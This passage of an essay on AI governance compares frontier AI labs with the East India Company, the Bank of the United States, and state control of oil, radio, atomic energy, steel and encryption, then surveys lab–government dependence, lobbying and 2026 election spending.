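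For its first 150 years, the company had little use for such a power in India. Historian Linda Colley's *Outsourcing Empire* review in the London Review of Books says the company rarely had more than a thousand troops and depended on local rulers, who generally refused to let it build forts. The Mughal emperor, who ruled most of India, could call on hundreds of thousands of cavalrymen.

As Mughal power broke up in the eighteenth century, the East India Company built an army to exploit the disorder. At Plassey in 1757 its commander, Robert Clive, defeated the ruler of Bengal with about 3,100 men against some 50,000, helped by Bengali commanders who had changed sides. The company put one of them, Mir Jafar, on the throne. It won again at Buxar in 1764, and the next year the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the revenue of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces.

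Parliament at first wanted a share of the company's money more than a say in how it governed. *East India Company Acts of Parliament*, a list compiled by the family-history society FIBIS, includes a 1767 act that recognised the company's right to the revenue in return for an annual payment to the Treasury.

By 1803 the East India Company had about 200,000 soldiers, which Dalrymple puts at roughly twice the size of the British Army. Colley puts the number at 250,000 by 1815. Phillips and Sharman say the company came to rule a fifth of the world's population. Its revenue in India reached roughly £30 million a year by the mid-1850s. Dalrymple says that by the end of the eighteenth century it was spending about £8.5 million a year in Britain, a quarter as much as the British government spent. For much of that century its London head office had as few as 35 staff.

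### How Parliament took control

Bengal's revenue did not keep the East India Company solvent. The company raised taxes during the famine of 1769–70, which killed at least a million people and perhaps as many as ten million, according to the Bloomberg columnist Gautam Mukunda in The Star's *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too* (2026). In 1772 a banking crisis spread from London across Britain and into Europe, and by autumn the company's directors were asking for a rescue. Parliament lent the company £1.4 million the next year. UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company* explains that, in exchange, the company had to recognise the state's ultimate authority over its Indian territories.

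Parliament took another 85 years to turn that authority into direct rule. It acted when the company was in trouble or when its charter came up for renewal, every twenty years from 1793, according to UK Parliament's *East India Company and Raj 1785-1858*.

| Year | Occasion | What the state gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Financial rescue | Regulating Act: ultimate authority over the territories; a governor-general with a council of four |
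| 1784 | Costly wars, failings of the 1773 act | Pitt's India Act: a Board of Control, six government appointees who directed policy; the final say on senior officials |
| 1813 | Charter renewal | An end to the monopoly on trade with India; a clause asserting the Crown's sovereignty |
| 1833 | Charter renewal | An end to the last monopoly, on tea from China; full authority for the Board of Control |
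| 1853 | Charter renewal | An end to fixed terms: the company governed only "until Parliament should otherwise provide" |
| 1858 | Revolt of 1857 | The territories, the revenue and the army |

After 1784 ministers directed policy while the East India Company ran the administration and continued to trade. Edmund Burke, the politician who called the company "a state in the disguise of a merchant", also tried to hold its former governor-general, Warren Hastings, personally responsible. He led Hastings's impeachment from 1788, but the House of Lords acquitted Hastings after seven years. William Dalrymple thinks Hastings was largely innocent of the charges, according to LSE Review of Books' *Book Review* (2020) of his book *The Anarchy*. In 1833, when the company was about to lose its last monopoly, Parliament still left it in charge of the administration. James Silk Buckingham, a radical MP quoted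 by The Victorian Web, called it "preposterous" to give such a role to "a Joint-Stock Association".

Under state supervision, the company's governors-general kept conquering territory, and by 1856 the company or its allied rulers held the whole subcontinent up to the Himalayas. Indian soldiers and civilians rose against it in 1857, and the company's army put the revolt down with great brutality. Parliament then transferred rule from the company to the Crown, but this did not make the government answerable to Indians, and Dalrymple notes that economic exploitation continued much as before.

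The UK Parliament's 1858 law, *An Act for the better Government of India*, shows how much the state still needed the East India Company's people. It moved the head-office staff into the new government department, though the minister could then reduce their number. It also let the outgoing directors choose seven of the fifteen members of the council that advised him. AI researchers could refuse such a transfer more easily than colonial administrators could, because competing labs would hire them.

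Phillips and Sharman give two reasons why company-states declined. As their territories grew, the cost of armies and officials used up the profits from trade. Meanwhile, European states learned to govern distant places themselves, with salaried officials recruited by examination, and so no longer needed companies to do it.

### The Dutch company and the Bank of the United States

The Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, used extreme violence from the beginning. By 1650 it had 150 ships and 15,000 men, and it had wiped out the population of the nutmeg-growing Banda Islands. Its end differed from the English company's. For most of the eighteenth century it spent more on governing its territories than it earned from trade, and by 1800 it was bankrupt. The Dutch state inherited its empire without having gradually brought it under control first.

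Both companies had armies and ruled people far from home. The Second Bank of the United States had no soldiers or colonies, so it resembles a frontier lab more closely than they do. Congress chartered it in 1816 for twenty years, and private investors held four-fifths of the shares. It kept the federal government's deposits, and its notes served as money across the country. It could also make smaller banks lend less by demanding that they exchange their own notes for coin.

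President Andrew Jackson thought this was too much power for "a few men irresponsible to the people". In July 1832 he vetoed a bill to renew the charter, and he won re-election that autumn. The next year he dismissed a treasury secretary who refused to stop depositing government money in the bank, and appointed one who agreed to stop. Nicholas Biddle, the bank's president, responded by calling in loans, partly in the hope that the hardship would force Jackson to back down. Instead, the hardship helped Jackson's supporters argue that the bank was dangerous. The charter lapsed in 1836, and the bank continued under a Pennsylvania charter until it failed in 1841.

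Jackson was able to end the bank's public role in less than four years because the bank had no means of resisting the law and its charter was about to expire anyway. But he had no adequate replacement. The United States did without a central bank until 1913, and historians still argue about how much his policies contributed to the financial panic of 1837. A lab that cut off its customers to put pressure on a government might repeat Biddle's mistake, and a government that closed a lab might, like Jackson, have no adequate replacement for it.

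### Authority without a charter

No frontier lab has a charter like the East India Company's, a legal monopoly, or the right to tax or judge anyone. The labs' influence comes from technology and capital. Mukunda points out that executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sat with the leaders of the G7 countries at a summit in 2026 and were "treated like peers". But they came by invitation, as he acknowledges, whereas company-states had a legal right to negotiate treaties with rulers outside Europe.

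The lack of a charter also makes the labs harder to control in one respect. Parliament could demand new terms when the East India Company's charter came up for renewal in 1813 and 1833, and Jackson could let the charter of the Second Bank of the United States run out. The US government has no such renewal date for Anthropic or OpenAI, which is one reason the Commerce Department relied on an export rule in June 2026. A licensing law with periodic renewals would give the government similar leverage, but it would also let officials threaten a lab for political reasons.

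Dalrymple sometimes measures corporate power by market value, as when he compares Nvidia, worth over $5 trillion, with the German economy. The comparison exaggerates Nvidia's size, because market value reflects all the profits investors expect in future, whereas gross domestic product measures one year's output. It is also little evidence of whether Nvidia can resist a government.

### Armies and orders from London

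The comparison mostly fails on military force. A review in Australian Book Review of Stern's later work finds that technology companies act like states when they regulate their platforms, but lack the East India Company's direct means of coercion. Mukunda replies that, to judge by the war in Ukraine, a company with drones might not need a quarter of a million soldiers. His example is OpenAI's partnership with Anduril to counter enemy drones. But the two companies are still only suppliers as long as the armed forces decide when to fire.

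Colley went further in 2020, when writing about the Chinese company Huawei. She suggested that a modern company-state would not need its own aircraft carriers if its technology let it control or subvert other people's. A lab would fit that description if armies depended on models it could secretly change or switch off. Anthropic could not do this with the Pentagon's version of Claude.

The English company's army is also a problem for Smith's argument that a state cannot tolerate a private force stronger than its own. In 1803 the company had about twice as many soldiers as the British Army, yet it never used them against the British government in the 55 years before the Crown took them over. Its troops were months away by sea, and its directors and most of its investors lived and owned property in Britain. Thompson's claim that no stable arrangement exists between obedience and independence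 also fits this history poorly, because the divided government that Pitt's act created lasted 74 years. He could reply that the company had already accepted the state's final authority in 1773, and that ministers would not have left it alone if it had claimed independence.

Distance protected company-states from their home governments. A letter could take six months to travel from London to Bengal, so officials on the spot made decisions first and explained them later. One Dutch official said, "we do things here as we best understand". The American labs have no such protection. Their headquarters are in the United States, and Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours of receiving a letter. Dalrymple gives a similar example from China, where in 2020 the authorities cancelled Ant Group's stock market flotation two days before trading was due to begin. Its founder, Jack Ma, had recently criticised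 financial regulators.

Officials today may know as little about a lab's internal models as the East India Company's directors in London knew about their agents in Bengal. No eighteenth-century government could shorten the voyage that delayed news from India, but inspectors today could learn much of what officials are missing within months if the law let them into the labs.

### Rescue and shareholders in Parliament

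Parliament rescued the East India Company because its collapse would have damaged public credit. Frontier labs have mostly relied on private investors, but some writers already want the government to prepare for that money running out. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) favour public ownership in that case. They argue that both labs began with promises to serve humanity, then gave in to the same market incentives as the companies their founders distrusted.

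The events of 1773 suggest that a rescue is a good time for a government to set terms, because a company in trouble needs money more than independence. But the loan also gave ministers a reason to protect the East India Company's profits. The Tea Act of the same year let the company ship its unsold tea directly to America and undercut colonial merchants, and protesters in Boston threw a cargo of it into the harbour. The law worsened a quarrel over British taxes that had begun in the 1760s, though Dalrymple overstates its effect when he writes that it cost Britain thirteen colonies.

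Many of the MPs who voted on the rescue stood to gain from it. Dalrymple says about 40% of them owned stock in the company, while Mukunda says nearly a quarter owned stock or were paid by the company in the 1770s. These figures are hard to reconcile, since Mukunda's is lower but covers more kinds of interest. Even a quarter would have been a powerful group in a close vote, and Dalrymple blames the long delay in controlling the company partly on its influence.

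His main modern equivalent is political spending, such as the $36 million that the largest technology companies spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025. This tie is weaker than the one in the 1770s, because a lobbyist has to persuade a member of Congress, whereas an MP who held East India stock was voting on matters that affected the value of his own shares. A public stake in AI companies would be a closer parallel.

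Dalrymple also contrasts the Regulating Act with the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Parliament intervened in 1773 to restrain a company's violence, whereas the Trump administration tried in 2026 to remove restraints on violence that Anthropic had placed on its own product.

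## How states dealt with earlier strategic technologies

In June 1914 the British government agreed to buy a controlling stake in the privately owned Anglo-Persian Oil Company because the Royal Navy wanted its fuel. Unlike a company-state, Anglo-Persian mattered because it sold something the armed forces had come to depend on, which is also why the labs matter to the Pentagon. Governments later faced similar choices over radio, atomic energy, steel and encryption. The results varied with who had paid for the technology, what alarmed officials, what legal powers they had and what the owners wanted in return.

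### Oil for the Royal Navy

In 1901 the investor William Knox D'Arcy obtained the right to look for oil in most of Persia. He and the Burmah Oil Company paid for years of drilling before their engineers found it in 1908. The Anglo-Persian Oil Company, founded the next year to sell the oil, was short of money by 1912. Henry (2021) argues in *Petroleum Politics and Persuasion* that Charles Greenway, who ran the company, won the British government's support by linking its commercial interests to the Foreign Office's political worries and the Admiralty's plans for the fleet.

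Winston Churchill, then the minister for the navy, defended the purchase in the House of Commons on 17 June (Hansard, 1914). He said the Navy had nearly 250 warships that burned oil wholly or in part, and that a ship designed only for oil could never go back to coal. He also argued that Standard Oil and Royal Dutch Shell dominated the world market, and that the Navy was paying more than double the price of a few years earlier. Another MP interrupted to say that at least half a dozen independent companies in Trinidad would gladly accept the government's help.

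Churchill based his case mainly on peacetime supply, calling oil "a problem of peace and a problem of price". In wartime, he said, the Navy could buy oil almost anywhere as long as it paid enough and controlled the sea. The Admiralty had first wanted only a twenty-year supply contract, but such a contract would greatly increase the company's value, so ministers decided that the state should own part of the company.

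The British government put £2.2 million into Anglo-Persian, most of it for new shares. The existing shareholders received none of the money, but they kept their shares in a company that now had cash for pipelines and a very large customer. In return, the government could appoint either directors with a veto or a majority of the board. The Treasury promised to use the veto only on matters such as foreign and naval policy. Churchill also planned to buy less than half of the Navy's oil from Anglo-Persian, so that the fleet would not depend on one supplier.

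Henry thinks ministers justified buying the Anglo-Persian shares by naval need, although commercial motives played a significant part. Churchill was fairly open about those motives, since he recommended the shares as a good investment in their own right. He had more reason to play down the strategic risks. Some people feared greater tension with Russia, according to Century Ireland's *British government buys Anglo-Persian Oil Company*. In a later debate recorded in Hansard, the MP Gretton complained that one of the most important wells had ended up in Turkish territory.

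The British government remained a major shareholder for more than sixty years and sold almost all its shares between 1977 and 1987. Its stake did not secure the company's oil, because Iran controlled the territory and nationalised its oil industry in 1951.

### Radio and the founding of RCA

Private companies also paid for most of the early development of radio. The leading company was British, and its subsidiary, American Marconi, ran many of the stations in the United States. General Electric (GE), an American manufacturer, spent more than $1 million on the Alexanderson alternator, a transmitter powerful enough to reach Europe reliably.

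A week before the United States entered the First World War, the navy secretary, Josephus Daniels, asked for control of every private radio station that the military could use. His letter, *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to President Woodrow Wilson* (1917), also proposed buying some stations. Wilson soon handed all non-government stations to the Navy by proclamation, according to a later account in the magazine Radio Broadcast. A 1912 law already allowed this in wartime, with compensation for the owners.

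*History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) describes another wartime measure. Several companies held overlapping patents on the best vacuum tubes, so none could legally make them without the others' consent. The government accepted liability for infringement, and manufacturers made the tubes until the war ended.

Daniels wanted a permanent government monopoly on radio, but Congress would not give him one, and many of his own officers disagreed. Admiral William Bullard, whom he chose to direct naval communications, asked for a different post if the job meant supporting that policy. A Navy insider's account in *Radio Broadcast* describes officers as eager to return the commercial stations to private owners.

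British Marconi wanted exclusive use of the alternator. It offered GE just over $3 million for 24 complete transmitters, and then another $1 million towards development costs. In April 1919 Bullard and Commander Stanford Hooper asked GE's directors to refuse, arguing that the sale would give Britain a monopoly on world communications. They had no power to forbid the sale, so they appealed to the directors' patriotism. Bullard also told Owen Young, a GE director, that Wilson was personally concerned. The evidence for Wilson's part is thin, because it is mainly what others remembered ten or more years later, when both Wilson and Bullard were dead.

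GE gave up the sale and was left with an expensive machine that nobody else could buy. The officers suggested that GE start an American radio service instead, and promised to help it obtain a government charter granting it a monopoly. Daniels hesitated to sign, and GE went ahead without the charter. It bought out the British shareholder in American Marconi. The shareholder's directors were reluctant, but they agreed to sell partly because they expected Congress to ban foreign control of American stations.

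The US Navy helped decide who owned radio technology without buying any of it. The Radio Corporation of America (RCA), incorporated in October 1919, took over American Marconi's stations, patents and staff, and the remaining American Marconi shareholders received RCA shares. Only US citizens could become directors, and foreigners could vote no more than 20% of the stock. Rear Admiral William Bullard of the Navy attended board meetings to present the government's views.

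The US government had much less influence over how RCA behaved. RCA became the only seller of the best vacuum tubes and refused to sell them to competing radio operators or to shipowners who did not use its equipment or maintenance service. Hooper, who had wanted a monopoly in 1919, told a senator in December 1921 that monopoly was "a very bad thing". The same month, Young wrote that he knew of no department with the authority to speak for the government on radio.

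RCA controlled about 2,000 patents by the time the FTC reported on the industry, according to Radio Broadcast. In 1930, eleven years after helping to create RCA as a national champion, the government sued it under antitrust law. EBSCO's *Antitrust Prosecution Forces RCA to Restructure* describes the lawsuit and a four-year investigation. The settlement in the Department of Justice's *United States v. Radio Corporation of America* made GE and Westinghouse give up their RCA shares.

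### Atomic energy as a state monopoly

University scientists in Europe and America made the early discoveries about nuclear fission. One of them, Leo Szilard, patented the idea of a chain reaction in 1934 and later gave the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. But no company was building a bomb before governments began. The United States spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project, its wartime bomb programme, and hired companies to build and run the plants.

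The chemicals company DuPont built and operated the plutonium-producing reactors at Hanford, Washington. Critics had accused it of profiteering from explosives in the First World War, so it asked for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. It also gave up any patent rights from the work, and the government protected it against losses. DuPont did not want to stay in the business and left Hanford in 1946, so the government never had to take the plants or the plutonium from it.

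The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, moved the Manhattan Project from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Only the commission could own fissile material or the plants that produced it in quantity. Private prospectors could still mine uranium ore, but in practice they could sell it only to the commission. The Act also banned patents on atomic weapons and cancelled existing ones, with compensation.

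The Act's secrecy rule went further by making information about building weapons, producing fissile material or using it for power secret from the moment anyone thought of it until officials released it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The Act also stopped the US government from sharing most of this information with Britain and Canada, which had worked on the bomb during the war. Britain passed its own law that autumn, which gave a minister control over atomic energy.

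The secrecy rule has been seriously challenged in court only once. In 1979 the Energy Department obtained a court order stopping *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, although the article's author had worked from public sources. The department dropped the case when others published similar material, so no higher court decided whether the government can make a private citizen's own conclusions secret.

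In 1954 Congress ended part of the government's nuclear monopoly by allowing companies to own and run nuclear power stations under licence. The government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964 and of the weapons permanently. The Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote and regulate the new industry. Critics complained in the 1960s that the commission's safety rules were too weak, and Congress later split the two jobs between separate agencies.

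### The steel mills and three kinds of presidential power

In April 1952, during the Korean War, a strike was about to stop most American steel production. Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over the mills. The companies' managers kept their jobs but now worked for the government. No statute gave Truman this power. The Defense Production Act allowed some seizures of property at the time, but government lawyers considered its procedure too slow.

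The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three on 2 June, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Truman returned the mills at once, and the steelworkers went on strike for seven weeks. Courts still rely on the separate opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who divided presidential actions into three categories:

1. Congress has authorised the action, expressly or by implication. The president's power is then at its greatest.
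2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", in which the answer may depend on events.
3. The action conflicts with what Congress wants. The president's power is then "at its lowest ebb".

Jackson put the steel seizure in his third category, where a president acts against the will of Congress, because Congress had provided other ways to deal with such emergencies and Truman had not used them. An order under the Defense Production Act for a model that a lab already sells would probably belong in the first category, where Congress has authorized the action. The June export directive would probably belong there too, if export law covers remote access to a model. Seizing a lab by decree would at best fall in the second category, the "zone of twilight" where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. A court could well put it in the third,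 because Congress let the old requisition power lapse.

*Youngstown* protects a steel company better than it would protect a lab. Truman could return the mills after eight weeks in much the same condition. Officials who had held a lab for eight weeks could have copied its models, and a judge would have trouble checking that they had obeyed an order to delete the copies. The lab would also have lost two months of research.

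### Encryption

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, published a way for strangers to exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. Until then, strong codes had been used mostly by armies and spies. The next year, an NSA employee warned an engineering society that publishing such research might break export law.

By the early 1990s the US government classed encryption software as a munition. American companies needed a licence to sell products with strong encryption abroad, so they exported weaker versions. In 1995 a French student used computers at his research institute to break one message protected by an export version in eight days.

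The Clipper chip, announced in 1993, was the US government's attempt to let strong encryption spread while keeping its own access to encrypted calls. The NSA designed the chip for use in telephones. Government agencies would hold a copy of each chip's key, which police with legal authority could use to listen to a call. Buying the chip was voluntary, and few people wanted a telephone that gave the police this access. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed in 1994 that users could get round the access feature, and the project had ended by 1996.

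Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program on the internet. The State Department told him to register as an arms dealer and get a licence. He sued, and in April 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held that the First Amendment protects source code as speech. A panel of appeals judges agreed in 1999, but the full court withdrew that decision so that it could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before any rehearing took place.

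Bernstein's victory is therefore a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. It also concerned code that people can write and read, whereas no one can read a model's weights that way, so a lab would find it harder to argue that weights are speech. American software companies were also losing foreign sales because buyers abroad could get strong encryption elsewhere, and this commercial pressure probably did at least as much as the courts to change export policy.

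### The cases compared

| Case | Who invented and paid | What made the state act | Instrument | What the owners received | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil, 1914 | Private investors | High prices, fear of Shell | Majority shareholding | New capital, a large contract | Iran took the oil in 1951; Britain later sold its shares |
| Radio, 1917 | Private companies | War | Proclamation under an existing law | A right to compensation | Stations returned in 1920 |
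| Radio, 1919 | Private companies | A British bid for the best transmitter | Persuasion, promise of a charter | RCA shares, or cash for the British parent | Government sued RCA in 1930 |
| Atomic energy, 1942–54 | Universities, then the state | War, fear of a German bomb | Contracts, then a monopoly by law | Contractors' costs and fees | Private power stations from 1954; weapons still state-owned |
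| Steel, 1952 | Private companies | A strike in wartime | Presidential order without a statute | Their mills back | Supreme Court struck it down |
| Encryption, 1990s | Universities and companies | Fear of messages that officials could not read | Export rules, a voluntary chip | Freedom to export | Government gave way by 2000 |

### What predicts a takeover

War makes a government takeover more likely, but it is neither necessary nor enough. British ministers bought into Anglo-Persian in peacetime, while Truman lost his case for seizing the steel mills during the Korean War. Wilson was able to take over radio in 1917 because Congress had provided for wartime control five years earlier, but Truman had no such law for steel. No law clearly gives a president the same standing power over AI models. American fighting in Iran in 2026 helped the Pentagon in court against Anthropic, but the government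 did not try to take over a lab. A war with China might change that within days if Congress were willing to legislate.

A technology is easier for governments to control when it has a physical bottleneck. The alternator had one in 1919 because only GE could supply it, and fissile material was even easier to control because producing it took enormous plants. Encryption had no equivalent once the mathematics was public. In frontier AI, a closed model such as Fable 5 depends on its owner's chips and servers, but a model whose weights anyone can download is much closer to encryption software. A government could therefore control the newest closed models fairly easily, but that control would be less useful whenever an equally capable model became free to copy.

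The state funded atomic energy almost from the start, and this was the only one of these technologies in which it kept lasting ownership of everything that mattered to it militarily. Frontier AI labs are at the opposite extreme because they are privately funded, and in this respect they resemble GE or the steel companies.

The bomb also had no civilian buyers, which made a monopoly easy to maintain. Steel and encryption had many civilian buyers, and in both cases the government lost or retreated. Oil had a large civilian market too, yet Britain bought a majority of Anglo-Persian. A big market seems to discourage full takeover more than part-ownership, because a company with a government shareholder can keep serving its other customers. Markets can also grow after the state acts. RCA's founders planned a telegraph service, but Americans bought 100,000 radio receivers in 1922 and 550,000 in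 1923, and the Navy soon lost its leading role in radio policy. The labs already have a mass market, which makes them harder to absorb than radio was in 1917.

Officials in earlier cases feared foreign control of a strategic technology more than private control. In 1914, British ministers wanted to keep Shell, which was partly Dutch, away from the Persian oil fields. In 1919, the US Navy was satisfied at first with a private radio monopoly as long as Americans owned it. The leading American AI labs already have American owners, so Washington worries instead about foreign users, and in June 2026 it used export law to address that concern.

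Anglo-Persian needed capital and GE needed a market for its alternator, so both accepted terms that a richer company might have refused. A lab that ran out of private money would be in much the same position as Anglo-Persian in 1912.

The state did not take permanent and complete ownership of any technology in the table that private companies had created. Instead, it took shares, borrowed equipment for a war, influenced who the owners were or restricted exports. Six episodes are too few to separate the effects of so many conditions, but they make these milder forms of control a better first guess for frontier AI than a permanent takeover.

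### The bomb as a precedent

The atomic bomb is a weak precedent for questions about who owns AI, though people usually compare the two because both seem dangerous enough to threaten civilisation. The bomb was a government project, so its history shows how a state guards its own weapon, but not how it takes one from a company. Torenberg grants that no private corporation developed the real bomb, but dismisses the government's role in building it as "just a circumstantial point".

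Congress took almost nothing from anyone when it created a government monopoly on atomic energy in 1946. The government already owned the plants, the contractor at Hanford wanted to leave, and no customers would lose a service. Frontier AI labs differ mainly in this respect. If a law gave the government every frontier model, the government would have to compensate investors, keep researchers who had chosen to work for a private company, and decide what to do about millions of users.

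States would almost certainly not have allowed a private nuclear bomb, whoever had built it first. The United States banned private ownership of fissile material before any company had tried to make a bomb, and Britain took similar powers within months. When Congress opened atomic energy to companies in 1954, it still excluded weapons. No country with nuclear weapons is known to let a company own one. These laws suggest that if an AI lab had a system truly equivalent to a bomb, the state would demand control of it.

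But a ban is easy to pass when no owner exists to resist it. The American law of 1946 is no guide to what Congress would have done about a company that already had bombs, a thousand engineers and a profitable business, or to when an AI model becomes equivalent to a bomb. Until a model reaches that point, a government has to deal with a product that is mostly useful and sometimes dangerous, like radio or encryption.

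Congress could treat weapons and power stations separately in 1954 partly because they are different objects. Most power reactors run on fuel that would not explode in a bomb, and an inspector can tell a reactor from a warhead. But the same AI model can both draft a contract and find a flaw in a bank's software. To copy this approach, a government would have to separate dangerous capabilities from ordinary ones within one model, by testing models and limiting who can use particular functions. That is a harder technical problem than the Atomic Energy Commission faced, though it does not require the government to own the model.

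The 1946 secrecy rule may be the most relevant part of atomic history, because it covered private researchers whom the state had never paid. A similar rule for AI could make a lab's own training methods secret. It might slow the spread of dangerous knowledge, but it would also keep outside scientists from checking the lab's claims. *The Progressive* affair suggests it would fail once enough people could work out the same methods.

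### Famous cases and forgotten ones

Famous cases are a biased sample. Historians remember the Manhattan Project and *Youngstown* because the government did something dramatic, and few people write about technologies that officials left alone. People will probably also start with a precedent that fits their view, such as the bomb if they expect nationalisation or encryption if they oppose it.

The US government left the transistor in private hands. Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, showed it to military officers before announcing it in 1948, and they did not classify it. AT&T soon licensed it to other companies. The transistor became at least as important to modern weapons as radio was, so leaving it out of a comparison of strategic technologies makes state intervention look more common than it is.

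Temporary seizure of private businesses was fairly routine in the United States during the two world wars, usually because Congress had authorised it. *Youngstown* alone makes the practice look rare and unsuccessful. Wilson's government ran the railways from the end of 1917 until March 1920. During the Second World War, Roosevelt's administration seized dozens of mines and factories, often to end labour disputes, and later gave them back.

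In 1936 France nationalised much of its privately built arms and aircraft industry, with compensation, which shows that a democracy can take over private makers of strategic technology in peacetime. But the French state was by far the most important customer for military aircraft, whereas the US government accounts for only a small part of the labs' sales.

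## Partnership, dependence and governments without a frontier lab

When the British government bought a stake in the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, the company got capital and the navy got oil. Singh and Reuel (2025) argue in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* that writers on AI neglect outcomes like this, in which both sides gain. They object to the common view that a state or an AI company can gain power only if the other loses it.

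### Four ways to gain or lose power

Singh and Reuel define power as the ability of a state or an AI company to influence, constrain or enable what the other does. They distinguish four modes, according to who acts and whether the other side gains or loses power. The 2026 examples in the table are not theirs.

| Mode | Mechanisms in Singh and Reuel | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State strengthens companies | Subsidies, light rules, priority access to chips and energy | The White House opposed a Utah bill on AI safety |
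| State weakens companies | Export controls, antitrust cases, compulsory audits | The June directive against two Anthropic models |
| Companies strengthen the state | Surveillance, military tools, economic growth | The NSA used Claude Mythos |
| Companies weaken the state | Resisting rules, secrecy about models, threats to relocate | Anthropic refused the Pentagon two uses of Claude |

Anthropic supplies three of the four examples, all between February and June, so no single label describes its relations with Washington.

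Singh and Reuel's main example of a state strengthening companies is American policy since Trump returned to office. He repealed Biden's testing order, and his representatives argued against restrictive international rules at a summit in Paris. Google and OpenAI welcomed this approach and asked for looser copyright limits on training data. In January 2025 Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres by 2029. In one passage, Singh and Reuel attribute that sum to the Department of Energy, but it was to come mainly from the companies and their investors, while the government contributed political support more than money.

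Singh and Reuel give Meta as an example of a company that weakens states. Russian groups used its social networks to interfere in the 2016 American election. Russian and Ukrainian users also shared news there that the Kremlin wanted to suppress, and Russia banned Facebook and Instagram in 2022. Singh and Reuel admit that it is hard to tell whether a company like Meta undermines states deliberately or only gives others the means to do so. If Meta only provided the means, it weakened two governments without making the kind of decision that would qualify it as a centre of power.

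The framework sorts the effects of particular actions but, as Singh and Reuel acknowledge, cannot measure them. It also leaves out later consequences. A company that helps a state watch its citizens strengthens that state at first, but the state may come to depend on the company's software. Their objection shows that labs and governments are not always opponents, but it does not refute the claim that they are rivals over some decisions, because two organisations can need each other and still disagree about which of them decides.

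### What the labs and Washington need from each other

Government contracts bring in little of the labs' revenue but matter a good deal to the government, and these partnerships can lead to further disputes. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) says that Anthropic has engineers working inside the NSA to help with cyber operations against China. It predicts that military dependence on such models will lead the state to demand assured access and the right to override a lab's restrictions.

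The labs depend on several levels of government for energy. Singh and Reuel cite an International Energy Agency forecast that data centres worldwide will use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, more than double the present amount. They suggest that a government could restrain a company by threatening to cut it off from the grid. In the United States, however, state and local authorities make many of the decisions about land and power, so a lab with the president's support can still fail to get a building permit. Forty-three cities voted in November 2026 to restrict data centres, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

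Chip export policy divides the industry because Nvidia wants to sell China the chips that Anthropic wants withheld, and only the US government can decide the matter. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the government eased the rules in Nvidia's favour in early 2026, but by November members of both parties were pressing for stricter controls in the annual defence bill. One reason was a series of allegations that a large Nvidia customer in Singapore had helped supply restricted chips to China.

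The labs also need protection from spies. A company can guard its servers and check its staff, but it has no intelligence service to warn it of a foreign operation and cannot arrest anyone. Officials need the company's cooperation because the files they want to protect are on private machines. Once they help with security, they have a reason to ask who works at the lab and who can copy a model, which makes this kind of help hard to separate from supervision.

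Treating labs and governments as the only centres of power also leaves out the cloud companies that run the models. For example, Amazon's warning about Fable 5 led to the June directive. The Cairo Review therefore expects labs, cloud providers and governments to share control over releases.

### Lobbying

American companies may pay lobbyists to make their case to Congress and the administration if they disclose the spending. Lobbyists in Washington earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026), and Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most.

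Anthropic and OpenAI spend less on lobbying than Meta, but their budgets have grown quickly. Between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's spending rose from $360,000 to $1.56 million and OpenAI's from $560,000 to $1.02 million (Fortune, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million (Infobae, 2026), while Meta spent $5.9 million (Gold, 2026).

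Totals for AI companies' lobbying spending depend on the accounting. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, puts the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for the third quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. Infobae gets only $5.79 million by adding the three companies' filings, and attributes the gap to different reporting methods.

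The labs' own lobbying does not fit the claim that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for secure AI, made to POGO. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls and AI safety standards among Anthropic's subjects. OpenAI discussed safety oversight with officials, and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. The subjects alone don't show what the lobbyists asked for, but Anthropic has publicly supported mandatory testing and tighter chip controls.

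### Money in the November 2026 elections

AI money also went into the congressional elections through super PACs, campaign groups that may spend without limit if they do not coordinate with a candidate. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, wants light federal regulation. Public First wants stricter rules, and Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a related non-profit on condition that none of it goes to elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

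The individual totals below come from NDTV Profit for Musk and from *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) for the other donors.

| Source of the money | Reported spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | More than $445 million | Republicans lost nearly all statewide races in Texas, where he spent about $224 million |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | $116 million, mainly to Republicans | Democrats won both houses of Congress |
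| Public First | More than $63 million | 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 41 of its 48 congressional candidates won, with two races still undecided |
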